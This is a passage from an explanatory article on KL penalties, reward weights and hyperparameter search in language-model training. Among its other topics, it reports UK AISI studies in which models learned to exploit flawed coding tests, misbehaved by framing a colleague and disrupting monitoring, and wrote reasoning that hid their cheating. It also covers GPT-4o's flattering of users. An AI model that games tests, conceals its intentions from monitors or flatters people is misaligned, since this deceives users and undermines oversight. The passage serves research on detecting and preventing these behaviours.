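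With a 32-billion-parameter model, the KL penalty worked better than mixing in 5% selected safe data on three of the four datasets. On average, the model gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time with the penalty, 4.5% with the selected data and 30.3% with neither. Using more safe data helped but made training more expensive. The best defence may therefore depend on the size of the model and how far the customer's task is from what the model already does.

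The protection may also be short-lived. According to Kaczér and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that the misalignment spread after only a little training without the penalty. If so, a company would have to apply the penalty every time a customer fine-tuned the model.

### Training on coding tasks with exploitable tests

In narrow fine-tuning, the bad behaviour comes from the training examples, whereas in reinforcement learning a model can discover it by exploiting a flaw in the reward. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned to exploit coding tasks from the company's own training also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Outside researchers could not repeat the experiment exactly because they lacked both Claude's weights and the details of Anthropic's training.

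The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tried to reproduce the result with open models. Golechha, Black and Bloom describe the attempt in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (March 2026). They trained four models: the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 and the 20- and 120-billion-parameter versions of OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

The tasks were competitive programming problems, chosen to be so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them. The researchers built three flaws into the testing system, each letting a program pass without solving the problem. The prompt described these flaws and told the model not to use them. A response earned 4 points for passing the tests and 1 for putting its reasoning in the right format, with no penalty for cheating. The researchers used DAPO's training method, with β set to 0, 0.005 or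 0.02.

All four models learned to cheat at most values of β. In a separate sweep that went up to β = 0.1, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model learned the exploits faster when β was lower. The KL penalty probably didn't prevent cheating because it was smaller than the reward. At β = 0.02, a model that goes from using an exploit once in 1,000 attempts to using it every time loses only about 0.14 points, while passing the tests earns 4 points.

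Some of the models also misbehaved outside the coding tasks, but not consistently. Most of the misbehaviour appeared in two tests, one for framing a colleague and one for disrupting monitoring. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo model trained at β = 0 framed the colleague 27% of the time, but it misbehaved only 6.4% of the time on average across all the misalignment tests.

The KL penalty had no clear effect on these averages. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo model scored 4.0% at β = 0 and 4.3% at β = 0.02. In the separate sweep, when the prompt described the flaws in the same way, the larger Olmo model scored 8.6% at β = 0 and 4.4% at β = 0.1.

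Chance could easily explain a gap of that size. In another experiment, two runs of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model framed the colleague 65% and 39% of the time, though they differed only in their seed. The researchers had taught the models in that experiment about the flaws through about 70,000 synthetic documents instead of the prompt, then trained them with β = 0.

The stopping point also mattered. In several long runs, the reward collapsed to almost zero, and then the model learned to cheat again, more robustly than before. A developer who tested a copy saved during the collapse could have concluded that the cheating had stopped. The researchers hand-picked most of the copies they tested from just after cheating peaked, so their scores do not show how misaligned a model would be at other points in training.

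### Does the penalty make written reasoning less honest?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of misbehaviour. This check works only if the reasoning matches what the model does. Golechha and colleagues call reasoning unfaithful when it does not match, for example when a model describes an honest attempt at a problem and then submits a program that cheats.

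In the researchers' March experiments, two runs of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model cheated at similar rates, but the reasoning was unfaithful much more often with a KL penalty of β = 0.02 than with no penalty (β = 0), even though the prompt had told the model to keep its reasoning faithful. The researchers did not claim that the penalty caused the difference, because they had not yet repeated the comparison with more seeds.

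In June, UK AISI published a follow-up, *Preliminary investigation*. The same three researchers trained the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model with and without the KL penalty, using three seeds, and had an AI judge compare the model's reasoning with its answers. The reasoning was consistently less faithful with the penalty.

They also ran one seed of Qwen 2.5 32B. About 70% of its reasoning was unfaithful even without the penalty, compared with nearly 100% with it, so the penalty cannot be the only cause. They suspect that Qwen had already learned to write correct-looking solutions to similar problems and kept doing so after it started cheating.

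They then tried two remedies. Applying the penalty to the final answer but not the reasoning roughly halved the rate of unfaithful reasoning. Keeping the full penalty but deducting 0.5 points for unfaithful reasoning made the reasoning almost completely faithful. Neither remedy was designed to stop the cheating, and the deduction could teach the model to satisfy the judge without revealing how it reached its answer.

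### Why might this happen?

The KL penalty applies to every token the model writes, including its reasoning. The reference policy rarely writes about cheating, so reasoning that openly plans an exploit gets a larger penalty than reasoning that resembles an ordinary solution. Both responses earn the same 4 points for passing the tests if the exploit works in each case.

Suppose the reference policy mentions an exploit in 1 of every 1,000 pieces of reasoning. At β = 0.02, always mentioning it adds about 0.14 points to the penalty. That is too little to stop the model from cheating but enough to favour cheating without mentioning it. Li and colleagues found that a KL penalty had a similar effect on answers, keeping the model close to the base model's habits whether or not they were good.

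The explanation depends on the exploit being simple. If the model has to work the exploit out in writing, it will fail the tests and lose the 4 points when its reasoning leaves the exploit out. Training then rewards reasoning that describes the exploit, and the penalty is too weak to prevent this.

Two observations support this account. Removing the KL penalty from the reasoning tokens made the reasoning more faithful. KL divergence on those tokens was also much lower in a run with unfaithful reasoning than in one where the researchers rewarded faithfulness. The penalty made up only about 2% to 3% of the total training loss, so even a small penalty may be enough to make reasoning less faithful.

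The Olmo model also learned the exploits without the penalty, and its reasoning then mostly described them. This is evidence against one alternative explanation the researchers considered, that the model had memorised the three exploits, which worked on every problem, and no longer needed to reason about them. They also considered that the model might work out the exploit internally without writing anything down, which could account for some of the unfaithful reasoning that remained when the penalty covered only the final answer. Suppression by the penalty is UK AISI's current hypothesis, and it says that a clear account of the mechanism needs more experiments.

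### Could it happen in commercial training?

The same problem could arise in a commercial training run under three conditions: the tests have flaws, the model can exploit them without written reasoning, and something in the training discourages reasoning about them. The exploits in Anthropic's 2025 study came from the company's real training tasks, so the first condition is realistic. To test the second, UK AISI gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini several environments with known flaws. The models could almost always identify an exploit without first reasoning in writing.

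The third condition is harder to assess because the largest companies do not disclose their current settings. UK AISI counts Kimi's penalty as essentially the same kind of pressure. But Kimi K2.5 has no frozen reference policy, so its penalty slows changes in the reasoning without pulling it back towards the original model's style. This penalty may therefore affect honesty less, and the UK AISI experiments did not test it.

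Other training choices, such as penalising length or training a model to imitate another model's token probabilities, can put similar pressure on reasoning. Some companies say they do not train on their models' reasoning, because doing so could teach a model to hide its intentions. UK AISI argues that these companies should also report any KL penalty that covers the reasoning, since the penalty shapes the reasoning even when no reward is based on it.

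### Are models with honest reasoning more misaligned?

In the June experiments, models that cheated and said so in their reasoning were about three times as likely to misbehave in the misalignment tests as models that cheated without saying so. This held both for models trained without the penalty and for models trained with the penalty and the deduction for unfaithful reasoning. The second case is more informative because the penalty stayed in place and only the honesty of the reasoning changed.

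UK AISI suggests that a model which repeatedly reasons about cheating may learn a more general lesson about how to behave, while one that cheats without mentioning it may only memorise the trick. If so, developers face a trade-off, because training that keeps the cheating visible in the model's reasoning also makes the misbehaviour more likely to spread to other situations.

A simpler explanation for at least part of the difference is that a model that has learned to keep its intentions out of its reasoning may also show less of its misalignment in the tests, as Golechha and colleagues acknowledged in March. Their earlier results were mixed. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo model scored higher on misalignment without the penalty, when its reasoning described the cheating. The 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning was also much more faithful at β = 0 than at β = 0.02, but its misalignment score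 was almost the same at both settings.

The danger in choosing β is that a lower misalignment score can come with cheating that is harder to detect. Testing the model directly for cheating, and comparing its reasoning with its answers, would show whether this has happened.

### Changing the weights of several rewards

β is not the only setting with side effects of this kind. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this partly to a change in the rewards.

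OpenAI trains its chat models on several weighted rewards for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

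Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but changes that look beneficial separately can still favour flattery when combined. Suppose the main reward scores a candid answer 0.6 points above a flattering one, and each of two new rewards favours the flattering answer by 0.4. The candid answer still leads by 0.2 with either new reward alone, but the flattering answer leads by 0.2 when both are added.

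Under the formula for the best policy, this small difference produces a large change in behaviour. At β = 0.1, a lead of 0.2 multiplies an answer's odds relative to the other by e², or about 7.4. Adding the second reward therefore moves the odds towards flattery by a factor of about 55. Testing each reward separately would miss this problem, which appears only when they are combined. OpenAI has not published the weights it used, so outsiders cannot tell how large the real change was.

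OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the model's sycophancy. The model did well on the standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release checks tested for sycophancy. The user trial was also poorly suited to finding this fault, since it relied partly on the same kind of user approval that the new reward had favoured.

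OpenAI released the update anyway and began to withdraw it three days after the rollout finished. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to refine its training techniques and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. It later said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block releases over problems with a model's general behaviour, even when user trials looked good.

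## How are settings searched for, and how far does noise mislead the search?

Developers search for settings by training a model with each of several settings and keeping the setting that scores best. Better search methods need fewer runs, but each run's score still depends partly on its random seed. The choice of score also matters, because a search that maximises training reward will favour the weakest KL penalty on the list.

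### Manual tuning, grids and random search

In manual tuning, a developer looks at the results so far and chooses the next setting by judgement. This may take only a few runs, but it has no fixed rule for telling an improvement from a lucky seed. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) used a minimal search of this kind, choosing β values of 0.02 and 0.03 because the gold reward was showing some improvement.

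Grid search takes a list of values for each setting and trains a model with every combination. The lists are often very short. *Reinforce LLM Reasoning through Multi-Agent Reflection* (2025) tried β at 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 for its DPO training. It used 0.1 for every model that wrote answers and for two of the three models that criticised them, but 1.0 for the third. The number of runs also grows quickly as settings are added, and trying three values for each of seven settings takes 3⁷, or 2,187, runs.

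Random search draws each combination of settings at random from chosen ranges. Nine random draws test nine values of β, whereas nine runs on a three-by-three grid test only three. However many settings there are, 60 draws have a 95% chance of including at least one of the best 5% of combinations. Noise does not affect which combinations are tried in a grid or random search, because neither method uses earlier scores to choose the next trial. Identifying a combination that is among the best is harder, because both methods select the highest score without allowing for noise.

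### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far. This model predicts a score for every untested setting and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. A formula called the acquisition function then picks the next trial. The most common one, expected improvement, is the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best score so far, counting any worse result as zero.

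Suppose the best score so far is 0.70. Candidate A has a predicted score of 0.69 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and candidate B has a predicted score of 0.66 with a standard deviation of 0.06. The expected improvement is 0.0008 for A and 0.0091 for B, so the search tries B, which has a lower predicted score but a greater chance of a large gain.

This calculation treats the 0.70 as exact. If that run was lucky and its setting really averages 0.66, the search may keep testing similar settings to no benefit. Noise-robust versions treat past scores as uncertain too. They simulate many plausible sets of true scores and average the expected improvement over them.

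Each trial is normally a full training run, and the search needs its result to choose the next trial well. *Automatic Configuration of LLM Post-Training Pipelines* (2026) calls the required number of trials impractical when each trial runs an expensive pipeline of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

### Successive halving

Successive halving starts many settings on short runs, drops the worst half, trains the rest for longer and repeats. For example, 16 settings might train for an eighth of a full run, the best eight continue to a quarter, the best four to a half, and the best two to the end. The total training is equivalent to five full runs instead of 16.

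The saving depends on early scores predicting final ones. Over-optimisation can make early scores misleading, because a weak penalty may give the fastest early gains and the worst final model. Training can also collapse late, as it did in the TMax experiments. *Automatic Configuration* adds that results from early supervised fine-tuning may correlate only weakly with results after reinforcement learning.

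In *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) cut the average trial time further by testing most settings on a much smaller model from the same family. For Qwen 2.5 7B on grade-school mathematics, the average trial took 8.8 hours with random search, 2.2 hours with BOHB (an existing method that combines Bayesian optimisation with early stopping) and 0.59 hours with the small model. In 48 hours, that allows about 5 trials with random search, 22 with BOHB and 81 with the small model.

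The 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy over four benchmarks was 75.9% with the training software's recommended settings, 77.6% with random search, 78.1% with BOHB and 79.7% with the new method. The results have no error bars, so the smaller gaps are uncertain.

This shortcut works only if settings rank in a similar order on the small and large models. In a check on five settings, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.90, which random orderings would reach about 4% of the time. But some high learning rates that worked well on the small model seemed to make the large one overfit.

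### Population-based training

Population-based training runs several models at once and changes their settings during training. At intervals, it replaces the weights and settings of weak models with those of strong ones, and it randomly changes settings to try new values. It produces a trained model and a history of the settings used, so there may be no single value to reuse.

*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to verifiable rewards. It allows for noise by acting only on large gaps between models. If a model is in the bottom quarter and trails the best one by more than a set amount, its settings change at random. If it trails by a larger amount, it also copies a strong model's weights. Models are compared after the same length of training, so that none ranks higher just because it used more computation.

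Xu and colleagues compared a population of eight models with eight independent runs of the same length on logic puzzles. The population used four processors per model for 66 hours, or 2,112 processor-hours in total. From well-tuned settings, the population averaged 77.6% test accuracy and the independent runs averaged 75.4%. From a poor starting point, the averages were 76.4% and 40.9%. Copying strong models without changing any settings reached 70.1%, so much of the benefit came from replacing failed runs.

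Copying also carries a safety risk. If the validation score rewards an exploit, the model that finds it will look strongest, and copying will spread the exploit through the population.

Language models can also run the search. In *LLMZero* (2026), AI agents read the training curves and changed several settings at once during a run. They tended to raise the limit on response length steadily, but moved the learning rate and the KL coefficient up and down. All these methods search without derivatives, as does the much older Nelder–Mead method, which moves a small set of trial points towards better scores.

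### Why the winner looks better than it is

Suppose ten settings each produce harmful answers to 5% of test prompts on average, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point between seeds. If a developer trains one model per setting, the lowest of the ten rates will on average be 1.54 standard deviations below the true rate, so the best setting will appear to have a rate of about 3.5%. Retraining with that setting and a new seed will give a rate of 5% on average.

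This selection bias grows with the number of settings. If all the settings are equally good, the best of three looks 0.85 standard deviations of the noise too good on average, the best of 27 about 2.0 and the best of 100 about 2.5. If the settings differ, part of the winner's lead is real. When the real differences and the noise have the same standard deviation, half of the lead is luck on average.

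Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, measured this effect by tuning on some seeds and testing on others. The table shows results for three search methods on two classic control tasks, Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm) and Pendulum (balancing a pole). DEHB combines early stopping with an evolutionary search, and PB2 is a form of population-based training. Lower figures are better, and each is the average of five searches.

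| Task and method | One tuning seed: cost in tuning | One tuning seed: cost on new seeds | Three tuning seeds: cost in tuning | Three tuning seeds: cost on new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, DEHB | 71 | 341 | 76 | 381 |
| Acrobot, PB2 | 305 | 354 | 301 | 411 |
| Acrobot, random search | 78 | 137 | 88 | 99 |
| Pendulum, DEHB | 112 | 151 | 125 | 145 |
| Pendulum, PB2 | 78 | 841 | 133 | 171 |
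| Pendulum, random search | 89 | 168 | 151 | 159 |

In the worst case, the cost on new seeds was more than ten times the cost during tuning. On Acrobot, DEHB found the best score during tuning, but random search found the settings that worked best on new seeds. A developer who looked only at the tuning scores would have chosen the wrong method and overestimated how well its settings worked.

Tuning on three seeds instead of one helped all three methods on Pendulum, but only random search on Acrobot. Using five or ten seeds did not reliably help more. Eimer and colleagues recommend keeping separate seeds for the final test and publishing both sets, so readers can tell whether a result comes from the seeds used for tuning.

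They also found that performance, averaged over seeds, usually changed smoothly as a setting changed, so local optima were a smaller obstacle than noise. On harder tasks, DEHB matched or beat hand-tuned settings with at most 64 runs, whereas tuning one of the baselines by hand had taken 810.

### Is it better to repeat a setting or try another?

In *Quantity vs. Quality*, Hertel, Baldi and Gillen (2020) gave each search method the same number of training runs, so repeating a setting left one run fewer for trying new ones. They trained each method's winning setting 20 more times and averaged the results. The table shows scores after 100 runs on Pendulum and on Cartpole (balancing a pole on a moving cart). Higher scores are better, and Pendulum scores are negative, so the best is the one closest to zero.

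| Search method | Cartpole | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, noise-robust expected improvement | 158.3 | −387.3 |
| Bayesian, ordinary expected improvement | 148.5 | −467.5 |
| The same, three runs per setting | 151.9 | −436.9 |
| Successive halving | 134.4 | −472.6 |
| Random search | 139.1 | −449.3 |
| The same, three runs per setting | 123.0 | −490.2 |
| The same, five runs per setting | 105.7 | −444.6 |

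Noise-robust Bayesian optimisation did best on both tasks. Hertel and colleagues also concluded that running each setting more than once does not help, but their results are mixed. Repeats clearly hurt random search on Cartpole, but with ordinary expected improvement, three runs per setting did slightly better on both tasks. With smaller budgets of 25 or 50 runs, repeats did worse in every comparison except one, which was nearly a tie.

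How far noise misleads the search should depend on the size of the noise relative to the real differences between settings. Suppose a developer can do 30 runs, and both the settings' true scores and the noise are normally distributed. The table gives the winning setting's expected true score, in standard deviations above the average setting.

| Noise ÷ real differences | 30 settings, one run each | 10 settings, three runs each |
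|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.83 | 1.48 |
| 1 | 1.44 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 1.01 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.61 |

Repeating runs becomes worthwhile when the noise is about 1.4 times as large as the real differences between settings. The ratio may be well below that in a search over very different learning rates, but it could easily be higher in a search over a few similar values of β.

### How often do three seeds give the wrong answer?

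Researchers often use only three seeds per setting. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, tested how reliable this is. They ran four algorithms on six small tasks, with 250 runs per setting, to establish the correct ranking. They then simulated 10,000 research papers by drawing small samples from these runs and using them to tune and rank the algorithms for each paper.

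With three runs per setting, the ranking was wrong in 7% to 54% of the simulated papers, depending on the task. With 30 runs, the error rate still reached 22% on one task. Reducing it to 1% or less on all six tasks took 100 runs.

Averaging a few runs can mislead a search, partly because results do not always cluster around their average. In one experiment, researchers trained the DQN algorithm on Cartpole with default settings, and about 70% of runs scored near 20 while 30% scored near 250. The average is about 89, a score that hardly any run gets. If a developer averages three such runs, there is a 34% chance that all three scored near 20 and a 22% chance that at least two scored near 250. Reward hacking could produce the same pattern, since one run may discover an exploit that another never finds.

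Patterson and colleagues suggest putting the scores from all the tasks on a common scale, then choosing one setting for all of them. Three runs per task were then enough to choose the settings. After 250 further runs with each chosen setting, the overall ranking of the algorithms was correct in all 10,000 simulated papers. Tuning on only two of the six tasks made the ranking unreliable again, even with 100 runs per setting.

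The shared setting sometimes gave very poor results on individual tasks. One algorithm did worse than random actions on two of the six tasks, because its setting was chosen for the best overall result across all six. A developer who averages several safety tests could similarly choose a model that fails one of them badly.

### How noisy is language-model training?

The last three studies used classic control problems, simulated robots and video games, with networks much smaller than language models. Experiments from 2026 show that seeds also affect results for language models, but the size of the effect varies greatly with the setting and the measurement.

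Xu and colleagues did eight independent runs with well-tuned settings, changing only the seed. The run with the best validation score got 78.0% on the test puzzles, and the run with the worst got 73.0%. With the poor settings, these figures were 45.9% and 26.7%. Unstable settings are therefore worse on average and harder to measure.

A difference of a few points can be real if it appears with every seed. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a new training method beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.4 percentage points with each of three seeds at both model sizes, while the standard deviation between seeds was only 0.4 to 0.6 points. In the main experiment of *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026), a variant of GRPO solved 8.6% of competition problems on the first attempt, compared with 7.6% for ordinary GRPO, but the variant did slightly worse with two other seeds. Its advantage with 256 attempts per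 problem held for all three seeds.

The noise also differs between outcomes of the same run. In *QLPO* (2026), a method for shortening answers changed a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 0.3 points, less than the standard deviation between seeds. Its effect on length was much clearer, with the average falling by 27%.

Behaviour can be noisy too. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) measured how far models agreed with Democratic Party positions after five kinds of post-training. The typical variation between three seeds ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and the training method, so the noise measured for one combination may be a poor estimate of the noise for another.

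Developers often report only the error from having a limited number of test questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the same recipe with different seeds and found that the variation from training, which more test questions would not have reduced, was about twice as large.

### Telling a 1% failure rate from 2%

Rare failures make the comparison harder. Suppose one model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and another to 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of prompts per model must be about

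n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.02, this gives about 2,300 prompts per model. With only 200 prompts each, the two models would average two and four failures, and the worse one would do at least as well as the better one about 27% of the time. Telling a 0.1% failure rate from a 0.2% one would take about 23,500 prompts per model.

This calculation compares two finished models, but a developer choosing β wants to compare two settings. Suppose each setting's failure rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. Even with unlimited prompts, a single model from the better setting would look worse than a single model from the other setting about 8% of the time. Detecting the difference with the same reliability as before would take about five models per setting, each tested on 2,300 prompts.

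Real variation between seeds can be much larger. In Golechha et al., two models that differed only in their seeds framed a colleague at rates 26 percentage points apart. A developer could measure each rate very precisely and still learn little about the training setting that produced them.

### A search over 17 algorithms

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) is one of the largest published searches on language models. It compares 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs, using 2-billion-parameter Gemma models on three tasks: summarisation with a learned reward model, summarisation with a rule-based reward, and chat with a reward for helpfulness and harmlessness.

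For each algorithm, one study tried three learning rates, three weights for the KL term (0.05, 0.1 and 0.3) and three values of a setting specific to that algorithm, giving 27 combinations per task. It selected the best runs by reward and word overlap with reference texts, then used a 7-billion-parameter model to compare the selected models' answers with the starting model's on 200 prompts.

The search results were fairly clear for the learning rate. Among the 16 algorithms that by my count have full entries for all three tasks, the lowest value was best in 33 of 48 cases.

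 That value was at the edge of the grid, so an even lower one might have done better.

The best KL weight showed no such pattern. In the same 48 cases, 0.05 was best 17 times, 0.1 was best 16 times and 0.3 was best 15 times. This is almost an even split, although Spangher and colleagues describe the best values as towards the lower end of the range. DPO did best with 0.05 on one task and 0.3 on the other two. Only four algorithms had the same best weight on all three tasks, and about two would by chance.

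This could mean that the KL weight made little difference to the score, that the best value depends on the algorithm and task, or that noise determined which combinations scored best. The published tables don't show which explanation is right, because they list each algorithm's best combination without the scores of the other 26.

Win rates against the starting model ranged from 35% to 75% on summarisation and from 42% to 69% on chat. The lowest-ranked algorithms are clearly worse than the highest-ranked, but the order near the top is unreliable. On summarisation, GRPO led with 75% and the next three algorithms each had 69%. That 6-point gap is within the margin of error, which is about 9 points for a difference between two win rates near this level with 200 prompts per algorithm.

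The judge was also right only about 70% of the time. If its mistakes were random, they would shrink a true difference of 10 points to 4.

### How close do tuned runs get to the best possible result?

An ordinary search shows which run was best, but not how much better a run could have been. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) calculates the highest average reward that any policy can reach at a given KL divergence.

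Their starting point is the formula for the best policy π\*, which rearranges to r = β ln(π\*/π_ref) + β ln Z. Averaging this over the best policy's responses, then over the reference policy's responses, and subtracting the second result from the first gives

gain in reward = β × [KL(π\* ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π\*)]

In the first section's three-answer example at β = 1, the two divergences are 0.174 and 0.143 nats, and the mean proxy reward rises by their sum, 0.317.

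Developers can estimate the gain and the KL divergence before training by sampling responses from the reference model and weighting each by exp(r/β). About 1,000 samples per prompt were enough for most values of β. The estimate is less accurate when β is small, because a few high-reward responses dominate it. It would also miss an exploit too rare to appear in the samples.

The researchers compared this limit with 56 training runs that used different values of β, learning rates and other settings. The table shows each run's highest reward gain within the KL range studied.

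| Method | Safe answers, 7B model | Summaries, 1B model |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical limit | 2.76 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-n sampling | 2.72 | 0.385 |
| GRPO, worst to best run | 1.89 to 2.12 | 0.175 to 0.282 |
| PPO, worst to best run | 0.92 to 2.08 | 0.011 to 0.214 |

The best GRPO runs reached 77% and 73% of the limit. Best-of-n sampling almost reached it, but has to generate many responses for every answer. More tuning might have narrowed the gap for GRPO and PPO, but no run in either sweep came close to the limit.

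The sweep also shows how easily noise could determine which settings look best. Five GRPO runs on summaries have identical listed settings, yet their gains range from 0.249 to 0.277, and the best run in the sweep reached only 0.282. On the safety task, two runs with identical listed settings gained 2.10 and 1.91, a gap almost as wide as the range of all 13 GRPO runs. The seed alone may not explain that gap. Three other runs listed alongside the weaker one also gained about 1.9, which suggests an unlisted change between batches.

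In their PPO experiments on summarisation, Monteiro Paes and colleagues left the two highest-scoring runs out of their main comparison because the results were too noisy. This is a sensible precaution against picking a run that scored highest by chance.

### Which score should pick the winner?

All these gains are measured in the reward used for training, so they don't show whether that reward was right. This matters most when testing β because, apart from noise and failed runs, the weakest penalty gets the highest training reward, as in the first section's example.

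Subtracting the penalty from the score does not solve the problem, because a smaller β means a smaller deduction for any fixed policy. The highest achievable value of reward − β × KL therefore also rises as β falls. In the three-answer example, it rises from 0.87 at β = 1 to 1.13 at β = 0.5 and 1.85 at β = 0.25, while the gold reward falls almost to zero.

Comparing rewards within a fixed KL range can reverse the choice of KL penalty. In Monteiro Paes and colleagues' summary experiments, GRPO runs with eight responses per prompt and the same learning rate gained more reward within such a range when the penalty was stronger: 0.225 at β = 0.0001, 0.243 at β = 0.01 and 0.282 at β = 0.07. However, this was still the proxy reward, so a policy could score well by finding an exploit that needs little KL divergence.

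Benchmark accuracy is a better check for tasks with known answers, but it may barely change with the KL coefficient, β. Chen and colleagues found no clear difference in mathematics accuracy for values of β between 0.0005 and 0.005, while the learning rate had a large effect. A search that uses accuracy alone would then choose β mostly by luck. The choice could still affect safety. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, jailbreaks succeeded more often when β was 0.005 than when it was 0.001.

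An AI judge can measure behaviour more directly, but if the same judge is used for every comparison, the search can over-optimise its score too. Choosing the best of 50 models by a judge's score is like best-of-n sampling with whole models in place of responses. It favours models that were lucky on the test prompts and models whose scores are inflated by the judge's systematic mistakes. New prompts and seeds show which models were lucky, but finding the judge's mistakes requires a different judge, human reviewers or a known answer.

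Spangher and colleagues found that both the reward and the choice of judge could be misleading. Some models earned high rewards while repeating identical outputs, and one published example is a single word fragment repeated over and over. On summarisation, a 2-billion-parameter judge ranked GRPO slightly behind two other algorithms, while a 7-billion-parameter judge ranked it first by six points.

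The developer also has to decide whether to judge a setting by its average result or its worst. In Patterson and colleagues' Cartpole experiments, one learning rate gave the best average, a lower one gave the best single runs, and a rate four times the first was safest against complete failure. A company that will release only one model might accept some failed runs if its tests can reliably identify them. If the tests could miss a dangerous model, the setting with the best worst case is the safer choice, even if its average score is lower.

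## Can the penalty adjust itself during training?

An algorithm can raise or lower a penalty while the model trains. Developers then choose a target, such as a KL divergence of 6 nats or a ceiling on average harmfulness, instead of a coefficient like β. A target is usually easier to interpret, but it controls only quantities measured during training.

### The 2019 controller

The best-known rule for adjusting β comes from Ziegler and colleagues. At each update, their controller compares the measured KL divergence with the target:

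error = (measured KL − target KL) / target KL, clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

With a target of 6 nats and a measured KL of 9, the error is 0.5, which the rule clips to 0.2, so β grows by 2%. If the KL stays that high, β doubles in about 35 updates. At 6.3 nats, the error is 0.05 and β grows by 0.5%.

The researchers set a KL target of 10 nats when training a model to continue stories cheerfully and 6 nats for continuing them descriptively. With the controller, runs with different seeds ended at about the same KL divergence, which made their rewards easier to compare. But for summarisation they kept β fixed, at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

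Later recipes mostly did without the controller, probably in part because it reacts late. The KL divergence starts at zero, far below the target, so the controller first cuts β by 2% per update. If the policy takes 100 updates to approach the target, β will have fallen to 13% of its starting value by then. The policy then overshoots the target, and β needs at least another 100 updates to recover.

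*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports a similar problem in a PPO run that used the adaptive controller, starting from β = 0.05. Reward rose at first but fell midway through training. The policy had moved so far from the original model that the KL penalty outweighed the reward.

### Learning how much weight to give harm

The same idea works for quantities other than KL divergence. In constrained training, developers ask for the highest reward that keeps some average cost within a limit. The algorithm turns the limit into a penalty:

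reward − λ × (average cost − limit)

Here λ is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that rises while the average cost exceeds the limit and falls once the cost is below it. The 2019 controller adjusts β in much the same way, with KL divergence as the cost.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied this method to language models in *Safe RLHF*. They asked labellers to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, because a detailed answer to a dangerous question can be both more helpful and more harmful than a refusal. Labellers agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

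The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgments and a cost model on the harmlessness ones. Labellers also marked each response as safe or harmful, which gave the cost a meaningful zero: a positive cost means harmful and a negative one means safe. Ideally every response would cost less than zero, but reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so the researchers limited the average instead. They updated λ with this rule:

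new ln λ = old ln λ + step size × λ × (average cost − limit)

In the second and third rounds of training, the step size was 0.04 and the limit was −3. If λ is 1 and the average cost is −1, the cost is 2 above the limit and λ rises to 1.08. If the average cost is −4 instead, λ falls to 0.96. Because λ also multiplies the step, a small λ rises slowly. With the cost 2 above the limit, λ would take about 110 updates to rise from 0.1 to 1.

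Only λ adjusted itself during training, while the KL coefficient β stayed at 0.1 in all three rounds. The researchers chose the limit, the step size and the starting value of λ by hand.

Over the three rounds, the share of test answers that labellers marked as harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.5%, and human raters also found the answers more helpful. The multiplier explains only part of this improvement, because each round also used new preference data, and from the second round the researchers added prompts designed to attack the latest model.

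A comparison with seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100, better isolates the effect of adjusting λ. Weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but GPT-4 still judged them worse than the adjustable λ. This is a little surprising, because once λ settles, the best policy is the same as for a weight fixed at that value. The benefit may come from the path training takes, as it seems to with reference resets, or the best fixed weight may lie between the values tested.

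*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same λ update for models that process images as well as text.

### Constrained training with DPO

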